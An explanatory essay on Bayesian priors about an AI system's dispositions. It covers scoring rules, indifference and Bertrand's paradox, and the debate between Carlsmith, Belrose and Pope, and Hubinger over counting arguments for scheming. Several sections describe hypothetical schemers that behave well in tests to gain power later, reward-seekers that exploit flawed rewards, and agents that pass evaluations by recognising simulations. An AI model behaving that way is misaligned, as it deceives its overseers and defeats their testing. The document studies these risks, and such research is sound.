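# Choosing Priors About an AI System's Own Dispositions

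## What is being assigned a probability, and by whom

A prior about an AI system's dispositions is the probability someone assigns, before considering a given body of evidence, to a claim about how the system tends to act. Developers rely on such probabilities, stated or not, when deciding whether to release a language model that can run code, spend money or send messages without a person approving each step. Regulators and outside testers rely on them when deciding how much testing is enough. An AI system that plans its own work may also need such a prior, since a plan can depend on a forecast of the system's own later actions.

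Statisticians and philosophers have disagreed for more than two centuries about how to choose a prior. One long-standing proposal is to spread belief evenly over the possibilities, and some of its defenders argue that this limits how inaccurate a person's beliefs can be. The proposal is hard to apply to AI systems, partly because it is unclear which possibilities should share the belief evenly. Another difficulty is that the system may itself hold the belief about its own dispositions, and holding it may then change whether it is true.

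### Credence, evidence and the prior

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who is "70% sure" of having switched off the gas, and so has a credence of 0.7 in that proposition. A person's prior is the set of credences they hold before receiving a particular piece of evidence, and their posterior is the set they hold afterwards. A prior can rest on earlier evidence, as when a developer's prior for a new model draws on years of experience with older ones.

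Most Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who model belief this way, accept a rule for moving from prior to posterior, known as conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets it out as a procedure: drop to zero the credence of every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scale up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. The scaling preserves ratios, so a possibility that was twice as credible as another stays twice as credible if both survive. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the procedure amounts to Bayes' theorem:

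P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

The term P(E given H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose an evaluator has a credence of 0.8 that an AI agent will do no serious harm when a company puts it in charge of its servers. She runs the agent through a simulation of the job. She thinks a harmless agent would pass with probability 0.98, because the simulation raises a few false alarms, and a harmful one with probability 0.70, because the simulation leaves out many of the situations in which the harm would occur. If the agent passes, her credence rises to 0.784 / (0.784 + 0.140), or about 0.85. If it fails, her credence falls to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.060), or about 0.21. A colleague who accepts the same likelihoods but starts from 0.5 would move only to about 0.58 after a pass, so the two would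 still disagree about the agent because they started from different priors.

Bayes' theorem does not determine which prior is the right one to start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of the priors and describes two positions on it. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the probability axioms and any other requirements of coherence. Objective Bayesians also require a prior to be free from bias, which they usually take to mean following the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The disagreement often matters little in a field with abundant, representative data, because people who start with different priors reach similar conclusions, but data about serious failures of AI systems are seldom abundant and representative.

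### Failure rates, types of system and the meaning of "safe"

A disposition is how a system would tend to act in a given kind of situation, whether or not that situation ever arises. Researchers who test AI models mostly use the word "propensity" and contrast it with capability, which is what a model can do. The contrast matters for priors because a developer cannot infer a prior about safety from capability scores. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests in which models must weigh finishing a task against safety risks, found general capability "largely decoupled" from safety propensity, so more capable models were not inherently safer under pressure. Past models are also an uncertain guide to a new model's safety, because unsafe propensities tend to emerge unpredictably as models grow, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a language model.

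A hypothesis about a disposition may be a value for the system's failure rate, which is the chance that it takes a seriously harmful or unauthorised action in one episode of a stated kind. A prior about the failure rate is a distribution of credence over the values from 0 to 1. A hypothesis may instead be that the system is of a certain type, which points to a cause of its conduct. A reliably safe system almost never fails in any setting. An error-prone system fails by mistake, at about the same rate in tests and in use. A reward-seeking system does whatever would earn a high score from the process that trains or grades it, so it behaves well only to the extent that the process rewards good behaviour. A scheming system behaves well in training or tests in order to pursue other goals later.

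A type is more informative than a rate because it implies a pattern of rates across situations. The invented figures below illustrate such a pattern.

| Type of system | Failures per episode in tests | Failures per episode in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably safe | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Error-prone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reward-seeking | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Scheming | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |

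Suppose an evaluator assigns these types credences of 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, from the top row down. Weighting each type's failure rate by its credence gives an expected 7 failures per million episodes in tests and 127 per million in deployment. Error-prone systems account for about 96% of the expected failures in tests, but the scheming type accounts for about 79% of those in deployment, despite its credence of 0.01. Tests of this kind would therefore mostly measure how error-prone the system is, while the risk depends mainly on the credence in scheming, which the tests barely change. A scheming system and a reliably safe one are equally likely to pass, so passing leaves the prior ratio between their credences unchanged.

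"Safe" also needs a precise definition. Let S be the hypothesis that the system takes no seriously harmful or unauthorised action in a stated set of deployment situations. Without the stated set, S has no definite truth value, because an agent may avoid such actions when answering a bank's customers but take them when running the bank's servers, or avoid them on quiet days but take them under a deadline. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the similar point that which propensities predict a model's behaviour depends on the situation and domain.

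The probability that S is true depends on how many episodes the set contains, as well as which ones. If episodes are independent and the failure rate is θ, S is true over n episodes with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. At one failure per 100,000 episodes, that probability is 0.99 over 1,000 episodes and 0.37 over 100,000, and S is almost certainly false over a million. A vendor who calls this system safe and a regulator who calls it unsafe may therefore hold the same belief about θ but have different numbers of episodes in mind. Tests can also miss rare failures, since 1,000 test episodes at this rate would turn up no failure 99 times in 100. How much such a clean record should change a credence depends on the prior. The evaluator with the four types is unsure which rate applies, so their credence in S over 1,000 deployment episodes is an average across the types, about 0.97.

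There is some evidence that dispositions measured in tests can predict behaviour elsewhere. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models a propensity as a quantity with an ideal band, because too little of a trait can do as much damage as too much, whereas more capability never lowers the modelled chance of success. In experiments on six families of language models, the researchers pushed propensities in both directions and measured the shift. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. These results are good evidence that dispositions are stable enough to measure, but weaker evidence about deployment, which may differ from every benchmark in ways that affect the system's conduct. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* identifies building realistic tests as the main difficulty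 in measuring propensities.

### Whose prior it is

The designer of a system holds a credence in S and uses it to decide on release and safeguards. A regulator does much the same, but can forbid the release. An outside evaluator uses a credence to plan tests and report to others, usually with less knowledge of how the developer trained the system. The system itself may also hold one, though in a looser sense. A language model can state a probability when a user asks for it, and an agent can rely on some estimate of its own reliability when it decides whether to act at once or ask for confirmation. The two numbers may differ. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) rejects a related inference, from a model's questionnaire answers to how it tends to behave in deployment.

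Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, explain why it matters who holds the prior. Their prior is about how the environment works, what state it starts in and what the designer prefers, rather than about an AI system's dispositions. Earlier work commonly treated the prior as the agent's own starting beliefs, built in by the designer. Marklund and colleagues object that a built-in prior helps produce the agent's behaviour and so is part of the algorithm being evaluated, which means it makes little sense to evaluate the agent relative to that prior. They instead judge the agent by the beliefs of the designer or a third party.

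Suppose an agent is about to delete some files. Checking with a person first carries a loss of 1, and deleting files the person wanted to keep carries a loss of 50. The designer has built in a prior of 0.99 that such deletions are welcome. Under that prior, deleting without checking has an expected loss of 0.5, so skipping the check is the better policy. An evaluator whose credence is 0.9 puts the expected loss at 5, five times the loss from checking. The agent's policy is optimal under its own prior, but this doesn't justify the policy, because the prior is wrong. The same applies to S. If a developer trains a system to be highly confident in its own safety, that confidence is a feature of the system for evaluators to examine, and it gives them no independent reason to share it.

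Marklund and colleagues also separate empirical uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the facts, from specification uncertainty, which remains when the designer could in principle write down what is meant but has not put in the time and effort. A credence in S usually mixes the two. A designer whose credence is 0.8 may be unsure what the system will do, or may not have worked out which actions count as "seriously harmful", and more testing can resolve only the first uncertainty. The paper also treats the agent's policy as random, so its measure of performance describes the process of designing agents rather than one finished agent. Before training, a credence in S is likewise about what a process tends to produce. After training, it is about a particular model, and the record of earlier models is relevant only to the extent that this model resembles them.

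### Scoring a credence

Whoever holds the credence, evaluating it once the truth is known requires a measure of accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) uses the Brier score as its leading example. This score is the squared distance between the credence and the truth, with truth counted as 1 and falsehood as 0, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 in S scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if S is true and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if S is false. A credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. These figures are for S alone. Some authors add the score for the credence in not-S, which doubles the figures but doesn't change how credences compare, provided the credences in S and not-S sum to 1.

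The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a person expects a worse score from reporting any number other than their credence, provided that the truth of S does not depend on the credence. For someone with a credence of 0.8, the expected score of reporting x is 0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2x² = 0.16 + (x − 0.8)². Reporting 0.8 gives the lowest expected score, 0.16, while reporting 1 gives 0.20 and reporting 0.5 gives 0.25.

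The plain distance between credence and truth, without the square, is also a natural measure, but it rewards false certainty. Someone with a credence of 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 for reporting 1. Strictly proper rules are now the usual choice in arguments about accuracy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* notes. The Brier score is one such rule. Another is the logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a credence of 0.8 in S is 0.22 if S is true and 1.61 if it is false, and the penalty for complete confidence in a falsehood is infinite.

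The Brier score penalizes errors in both directions equally. A credence of 0.8 that a dangerous system is safe receives a penalty of 0.64, and so does a credence of 0.2 that a harmless system is safe. Multiplying the penalty by ten whenever the system is dangerous would reflect the far greater damage the first mistake could do. But the rule would no longer be proper, because someone whose credence is 0.8 would expect the best score from reporting about 0.29. The philosopher Ben Levinstein identified a general form of this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes: a leading accuracy argument for obeying the probability axioms fails when the importance of a proposition depends on how the world turns out. An evaluator who fears releasing a dangerous system does better to require a higher credence before release and still report her actual credence.

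## Uniform priors over kinds of system, and arguments from counting possible goals

An evaluator with no evidence about a system has no obvious reason to find one possibility more credible than another. Under the principle of indifference, she therefore assigns a credence of 1/n to each of n possibilities, exactly one of which is true. She has to list the possibilities before she can apply this rule, so it is less impartial than it looks.

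### How the list decides the answer

Suppose the evaluator lists two possibilities for a new AI agent, safe and unsafe, where "safe" means that S is true. The principle gives S a credence of 1/2. If she instead lists safe, error-prone, reward-seeking and scheming, S gets 1/4. She has learned nothing about the agent and has only divided "unsafe" into three. Philosophers call this problem partition dependence, where a partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true.

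She could divide further, since a scheming system's long-term goal could be almost anything. If she lists 97 such goals separately, she has 100 possibilities, so a uniform prior gives S a probability of 0.01 and scheming 0.97.

Testing corrects these differences slowly, because each pass in the simulation described earlier multiplies the odds on S by only 0.98/0.70, or 1.4. The table's figures depend on the assumptions that every kind of unsafe agent passes at the same rate and that repeated runs are independent.

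| List of possibilities | Prior credence in S | After one pass | Passes needed to exceed 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, unsafe | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Four types | 0.25 | 0.32 | 4 |
| Four types, with 97 schemers' goals listed separately | 0.01 | 0.014 | 14 |

The assumption of independence is generous, because an agent that passes by recognising simulations will probably go on passing them.

Always using the shortest list does not help. "Scheming or not" gives scheming a credence of 1/2, and similar two-item lists give 1/2 each to reward-seeking, error-prone and safe, so the four credences add up to 2. The evaluator can't always use the longest list either, because goals can always be divided further. A goal of making paperclips divides into making steel ones and making plastic ones, and each of those divides again.

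Joseph Bertrand, a nineteenth-century French mathematician, found the same trouble in geometry. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and then draw a chord at random. How probable is it that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable ways to draw the chord:

- Pick two points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point lands on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circumference. The probability is 1/3.
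- Pick a radius, then a point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a concentric circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

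Each method spreads probability evenly, but over a different quantity. In the same way, an even spread over a system's failure rate differs from an even spread over the logarithm of that rate. The question has a single answer only once someone specifies how the chord is drawn, and that answer then follows from the process rather than from indifference. AI systems also come from a process, and much of the dispute over priors about them concerns how far anyone can say what that process tends to produce.

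### Adding what is known: maximum entropy

A developer usually knows something about a new system, and the method of maximum entropy extends the principle of indifference to such cases. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of possibility i. It is highest when all the probabilities are equal and zero when one possibility has all the probability. A maximum-entropy prior is the distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies the known constraints.

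Suppose a developer considers three types of system, which fail in 0%, 10% and 100% of episodes. The developer knows from a long series of earlier models that the average failure rate is 0.05. A uniform prior over the three types implies an average of 0.37, which contradicts that record. Many other distributions fit the record. Credence in the always-failing type could be as low as 0, with the rest split equally between the other two types, or as high as 0.05, with the remaining 0.95 on the type that never fails.

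Maximising entropy picks out one distribution from this range. It gives each type a weight of e^(−λr), where r is the type's failure rate and λ is chosen to give the required average. Here λ is about 4.05, and the weights are 1, 0.667 and 0.0175. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 59% for the type that never fails, 40% for the type that fails a tenth of the time and 1% for the type that always fails.

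The result still depends on how the types are listed. Suppose the developer splits "fails a tenth of the time" into two types, error-prone and reward-seeking, with the same failure rate. With the same known average, the maximum-entropy prior now gives about 50% to the type that never fails, 25% to each of the two new types and 0.04% to the type that always fails. The split has cut the credence in the worst type by a factor of about 25. The constraint narrows the range of acceptable priors, but the choice within that range is as arbitrary as before. If the known average comes from tests, it also doesn't limit the probability of types that fail only in deployment.

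### The counting argument for scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines an influential argument that resembles the list of 97 goals. The argument concerns models trained by stochastic gradient descent. This standard procedure repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) in whatever direction improves its performance on a batch of examples, as measured by the reward.

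Suppose a company rewards a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. A model could earn a high reward because it values gold coins, something that closely accompanies them, or reward itself. Those are fairly specific goals. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all of future time, and any of these goals would lead it to collect the coins so long as performing well in training is a good way to gain power later. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that perform well, so, other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer.

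A cruder version of the argument would count all possible models, including those that perform badly. Carlsmith compares this to arguing that nobody will ever build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. In the argument above, only models that earn a high reward are counted, because engineers can select for those, and the conclusion is that most of them are still schemers.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not base his own view on it. The space of possible goals seems infinite, so the argument needs a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each region gets, instead of a literal count. The conclusion also follows only if training is about equally likely to produce each individual model, but classes of models may differ in ways that affect training. In his example, Bob is going out to eat in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican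 one. If Bob likes Mexican food better, the number of Chinese restaurants matters little. Someone who does not know Bob's taste might reasonably spread their credence over cuisines instead of restaurants.

Training can also outweigh a very large count, so schemer-like goals could vastly outnumber the others without being likely. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemer-like goals for each other goal that earns a high reward. If one step of gradient descent can at least halve the space of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run can include far more.

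Carlsmith finds a weaker version more convincing, which he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training will avoid it. The number of goals still matters, because Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the idea that a model performs well in order to get its developers a pay rise, which only one peculiar goal would lead it to do. He admits the argument is unprincipled and informal.

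Carlsmith's own probability of scheming, meaning that a model performs well in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power for itself or other AIs later, is about 25%. This assumes that the model is somewhat better than human level, coherently goal-directed and aware of its own situation, and that its developer trained it by standard methods on varied, long and realistic tasks. He describes the figure as a rough balance between two impressions. Scheming looks common when he thinks about possible goals, but very specific when he thinks of it as the explanation of a particular model's behaviour. An evaluator who gives a particular model a 0.4 chance of meeting the conditions, and ignores scheming by models that do not, would have a credence in scheming of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

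### The same argument applied to memorisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. In that argument, a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorises its training examples can do anything on new ones. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, so training should be expected to produce one.

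One example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008. The share of these that also get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. A uniform prior over these functions would make generalisation practically impossible, yet networks trained on such problems do generalise. Wider networks, which can express more functions, usually generalise better.

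Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that real networks can implement the bad functions, though ordinary training avoids them. The researchers added a reward for failing on held-out examples, which produced networks with nearly perfect scores on the training data and scores near chance on new data. In one case, many such networks lay close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data.

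Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference. In their view, the outcomes of dice and coins are equally likely only because people make them that way. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version, which applies the principle only to variables that explain the others. If an AI system had a separate component that stored its goal, and that goal explained everything the system did, one could apply the principle to goals without applying it to behaviours. The parallel with memorisation would then fail. Belrose and Pope reply that training a whole network at once is usually more efficient than keeping such a component, and that talk of a system's goal mostly summarises patterns in its behaviour. They conclude that the credence in scheming arising spontaneously should be very low, "perhaps 0.1% or less".

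Their parallel refutes any argument that relies on a uniform prior over functions, but it does much less to support the figure of 0.1%. Refuting an argument for a high credence does not by itself justify a low one, so they also need evidence that training disfavours schemers. They briefly offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its conduct sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. This is relevant, but an estimate as low as one in a thousand requires the effect to be strong and to persist in systems that developers train specifically to notice details and act on them.

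Carlsmith gave a similar reply, using the example of Bob again. Suppose the city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and last week Bob played golf. This shows that he doesn't always choose from the larger group, but it hardly shows that he avoided the Chinese restaurants. In the same way, Carlsmith argued that it might have been reasonable to give substantial weight to memorisation before anyone had trained such networks, and that the failure of this prediction need not lower the credence in scheming by much.

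The fact that networks generalise would count against scheming if the feature of training that explains it also worked against schemers. Carlsmith asked what that feature could be. A tendency to behave alike on training examples and new ones wouldn't work against schemers, since a schemer pursues the same goal on both. A preference for simple functions would explain generalisation, but some people think it favours schemers. Carlsmith's reply is a good one, because a competent schemer would do well on held-out examples where a memorising network would do badly. Networks' success on those examples is therefore much better evidence against memorisation than against scheming.

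He also thought that his critics lacked an alternative. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and nothing else is known, it seems right to spread credence over the residents in some rough way, even though nobody designed the town to be random like a die. He pointed out that a goal can sometimes explain behaviour as well as summarise it, since people buy tickets to New York because they have the goal of going there. The disagreement depends partly on whether future AI systems will have goals of this kind, because it makes little sense to count their goals if they won't.

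### Counting functions and counting programs

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had made a counting argument of his own, objected that the memorisation parallel relies on counting the wrong things. In his view, we should count the ways of implementing a function, and a simple function has far more of them than a complicated one.

Suppose a task consists of 60 yes-or-no questions, and the training data settle the answers to 50. There are 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one follows the rule behind the training data. If every set of answers is equally likely, the chance of generalising is 1 in 1,024.

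Now suppose that the system is a program 100 bits long, with every such program equally likely. Stating the rule takes 20 bits, and the computer ignores the other 80, so 2⁸⁰ programs follow the rule. A program that lists its answers needs 60 bits, one for each question, which leaves 40 free, so 2⁴⁰ programs give each list. Since 1,024 lists fit the training data, 2⁵⁰ programs give one of them. The programs that follow the rule outnumber those that list answers by about a billion to one. Both counts use a uniform prior, but over different objects, as in Bertrand's problem.

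Experiments on real networks support the same conclusion. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) introduces a method for estimating the probability that randomly drawn parameters would fall in the region around a trained network where behaviour stays similar. The estimated probability was lower for networks that memorised than for networks that generalised, and it was also lower for networks deliberately trained to generalise badly. The paper uses these results partly to check its method, since nobody knows the true volumes of these regions. The results still suggest that counting parameter settings would not predict memorisation, and so that the parallel does not discredit every form of counting.

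Hubinger's reply saves counting as a method, but it does not show that schemers are in the majority. His critics answered that training adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. They also noted that his own informal count had found essentially one way for a model to have human values built in. That can't be right for parameter settings, since a great many settings produce identical behaviour. Hubinger acknowledged that little good formal analysis existed in writing and said he expected more from experiments. Neither side had a count of the parameter settings that produce schemers, which would bear directly on the question.

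A similar exchange in May 2026 concerned whether a superintelligent AI would have goals compatible with human survival. One participant used Bertrand's problem to argue that counting goals requires projecting a complicated mind onto a simpler space, which may distort the proportions, as a Mercator map makes Greenland look nearly as large as Africa. A critic replied that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of almost any space, unless someone deliberately built friendliness into the space. The first participant called this a counting argument about counting arguments. He added that most sets of DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one without legs, yet evolution has made legs common.

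The two participants' views were closer than this suggests. The critic thought that counting sets a starting point and that almost all the work is estimating how each stage of training changes it. The other participant accepted that counting provides some evidence, but thought this evidence was weaker the less the count reflected how developers actually train these systems. If both are right, most of the effort should go into working out what training does.

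### Simplicity and the choice of language

Hubinger's count is closely related to a simplicity prior, which gives a hypothesis that takes L bits to describe a prior weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. In the example above, the rule takes up 2^(−20) of all programs and each list of answers takes up 2^(−60), the same weights a simplicity prior would assign. Steven Byrnes, in a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. For example, "The goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and if the rest is arbitrary, it can be completed in many ways, few of them helpful.

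However, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Suppose that a helpful goal takes 12 bits in one language and a schemer's goal takes 8. The simplicity prior then favours the schemer's goal by 16 to 1. In another language, which has a short word for helpfulness, the two might take 5 and 10 bits, and the prior would favour the helpful goal by 32 to 1. A program written for one general-purpose computer can run on any other with the help of a fixed translation program, so description lengths differ by at most a constant. Theorists often play down the choice of language for this reason, but a constant of 100 bits allows the weights to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. A large amount of relevant data would eventually overcome that difference, but evaluators lack data that separate schemers from safe systems.

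One response is to define simple hypotheses as the probable ones, but Carlsmith points out, as do Belrose and Pope, that simplicity is then no longer a reason to think a hypothesis probable. Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses to carry out a computation. Parameters are a real resource in training because a network can use any it saves to earn more reward.

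Measured this way, the advantage of a schemer's goal looks small. Any capable model has to understand honesty, reward and the purpose of its task, so a non-schemer's goal only requires connecting one of these concepts to the model's motives. Even if the model had to store a concept like "honesty" from scratch, Carlsmith estimates that it would take up at most a millionth of a model with a trillion parameters. A schemer also has to work out that good behaviour serves its plan and watch for a chance to act on it. If working this out takes ten steps of computation out of 10,000, it uses a thousandth of the computation available. This comparison suggests that a bias towards speed could outweigh a bias towards simplicity. But Carlsmith calls it a toy calculation, and parameters and computing steps are different resources, so it does not prove that schemers are at a disadvantage.

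A model's training data also affect which goals are simple for it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* observes that language models start from a vast amount of human writing and have to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early on, so these concepts are more likely to shape their motives. The goals that developers want may therefore have short descriptions in such a model's internal "language".

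Another participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay described a video game experiment that shows how both data and simplicity can matter. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent learned the intended one. However, the agent was much too simple to scheme, and a schemer that understood its training would have collected the coin wherever it was.

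### Starting from what training selects

If the right prior depends on the process, an evaluator can try to model the process directly. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains one such model, which treats a system's motives as "cognitive patterns", or ways of thinking that lead to actions. Some actions in training make the pattern behind them more likely to survive and influence the system in deployment, for example by earning reward. The evaluator diagrams these causes and effects and asks which patterns would contribute most to their own selection.

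Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake. They include the reward-seeking type described earlier.
- Schemers want influence in deployment as a means to some long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- Kludges pursue a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the known tests.

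If one way of behaving earns the most reward, all three behave much the same during training, but they may behave very differently in deployment. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to secure reward, including dangerous ones, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training. If the reward has flaws, the best-rewarded patterns exploit them, and a system that refuses to do so scores lower. How much credence to give the safe type therefore depends partly on how often the developer's training tasks reward misconduct.

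Small differences in selection can matter more than large differences in the number of possible goals. Suppose that a schemer and a safe system start with equal weight, and that each training update multiplies the schemer's relative weight by 0.9999 because its extra planning slightly lowers performance. After 100,000 updates, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 against the schemer. If the schemer instead started with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in its favor, about 693,000 updates would bring the odds to even. If the planning improved performance by the same small amount, the odds would move just as far toward the schemer, and if it had no effect on performance, they would not move. These figures are only an illustration, since gradient descent adjusts one network rather than selecting among many, but they show why even a slight effect of scheming on performance matters.

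When schemers and safe systems earn the same reward, training gives no protection of this kind. Krakovna (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, similarly concludes from experiments that a reward that does not favour scheming offers no inherent protection against it when scheming and safe conduct look alike in training.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also describes what the model leaves out. The most important omission is that an AI system may reflect on its motives and change them, which the author thinks might be the dominant influence. The model also leaves out the specific ways motives arise, and motives may keep changing in deployment as systems gain memory and communicate with one another. A prior based on selection in training is therefore most useful for systems whose motives change little through reflection or during deployment.

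### What counting can still support

Counting possible goals gives an evaluator reason not to dismiss scheming merely because the hypothesis is elaborate. Many different goals could lead to scheming, several of them by different routes, so a very low credence needs evidence that training works against schemers. Counting also shows why good behaviour in training is weak evidence about motives, since many motives would produce it.

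Counting possible goals or kinds of system does not support a particular number, because the result depends on the list and the measure that the evaluator chooses. Carlsmith's 25% and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% both depend on further judgements about how training works. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Carlsmith's applies only to models that meet his conditions. But an evaluator who turned his figure into a credence of 0.10 would still give scheming a hundred times the probability that Belrose and Pope give it, and tests that schemers and safe systems pass equally often would not narrow that gap. According to *From personas to intentions*, most existing methods for describing a model's character are not designed to distinguish between competing accounts of its motives.

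The share of random starting parameter settings from which training would produce a schemer would be a sound basis for a prior, because it is almost exactly the probability that training produces one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* proposes future research on estimating such shares for any given final behaviour. To do this for scheming, researchers would also need a way to recognise a schemer whose behaviour in tests looks safe.

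## What a record of safe behaviour shows under different priors

Suppose an evaluator runs a new AI agent through 1,000 test episodes and sees no failures. She wants to know how likely the agent is to fail in the next episode, and how likely it is to get through a million deployment episodes without failing. The second probability is her credence in S when the deployment set contains a million episodes. To calculate either probability, she needs a prior over the failure rate θ. Assume for now that episodes are independent and that θ is the same in tests and in deployment. Both assumptions may overstate how informative the tests are.

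### Three even spreads over a failure rate

Statisticians often choose such a prior from the Beta family, whose members have a density proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

The numbers α and β set the shape. The family is convenient because evidence changes only these two numbers: after r failures in n episodes, α becomes α + r and β becomes β + n − r. The mean failure rate, which is also the probability that the next episode fails, is then

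(α + r) / (α + β + n)

A Beta prior therefore works like an earlier record of α failures and β successes. Three members of the family are common choices for someone who claims to know nothing about θ:

- The uniform prior has α = β = 1. It gives equal credence to equal ranges of θ, so a rate between 0 and 0.1 is as credible as one between 0.5 and 0.6.
- The Jeffreys prior has α = β = 1/2 and takes its name from the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys. It puts more credence near 0 and near 1, and less in the middle.
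- The Haldane prior, which takes its name from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, is the limit as α and β shrink to 0. It is even over the logarithm of the odds of failure. Rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 get about as much credence as rates between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

*Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains that each of the three priors is flat on some scale. Probability theorists have disagreed about which scale expresses ignorance. This is the problem of partition dependence again, except that the prior depends on the choice of scale rather than on how the possibilities are listed.

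The uniform prior leads to Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of another success after s successes in n trials is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace applied it to the sunrise. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), he took the sun to have risen on 1,826,213 days, which makes the chance that it fails to rise tomorrow 1 in 1,826,215. For the agent with 1,000 clean episodes, the same rule gives a 1 in 1,002 chance of failure in the next one.

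Haldane's prior gives no usable answer here. Its density rises so steeply near zero that the total credence is infinite, and it remains infinite after a clean record. A single failure in 1,000 episodes would make the total finite and give a mean failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the observed frequency. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) points out that Jeffreys had derived this prior eight months before Haldane published it. Jeffreys later rejected it, and *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) connects the rejection with his demand that a theory of inference give the same results on every scale.

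### Jeffreys' rule and the change of scale

An evaluator can describe an agent by θ, its chance of failing in a single episode, or by φ, its chance of failing at least once in 100 episodes, where φ = 1 − (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰. Each number determines the other, but uniform priors over them lead to different credences. A uniform prior over φ gives a 50% credence that φ exceeds one half. A uniform prior over θ gives 99.3%, because φ exceeds one half whenever θ is above 0.69%.

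Jeffreys' rule avoids this conflict. It makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply data distinguish nearby values of a parameter. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) gives the Fisher information for a single episode as 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. The square root of this expression has the shape of a Beta density with α = β = 1/2. The density at θ = 0.001 is about 16 times the density at 0.5. This fits with an evaluator needing far fewer episodes to tell a rate of 0.001 from 0.002 than to tell 0.500 from 0.501.

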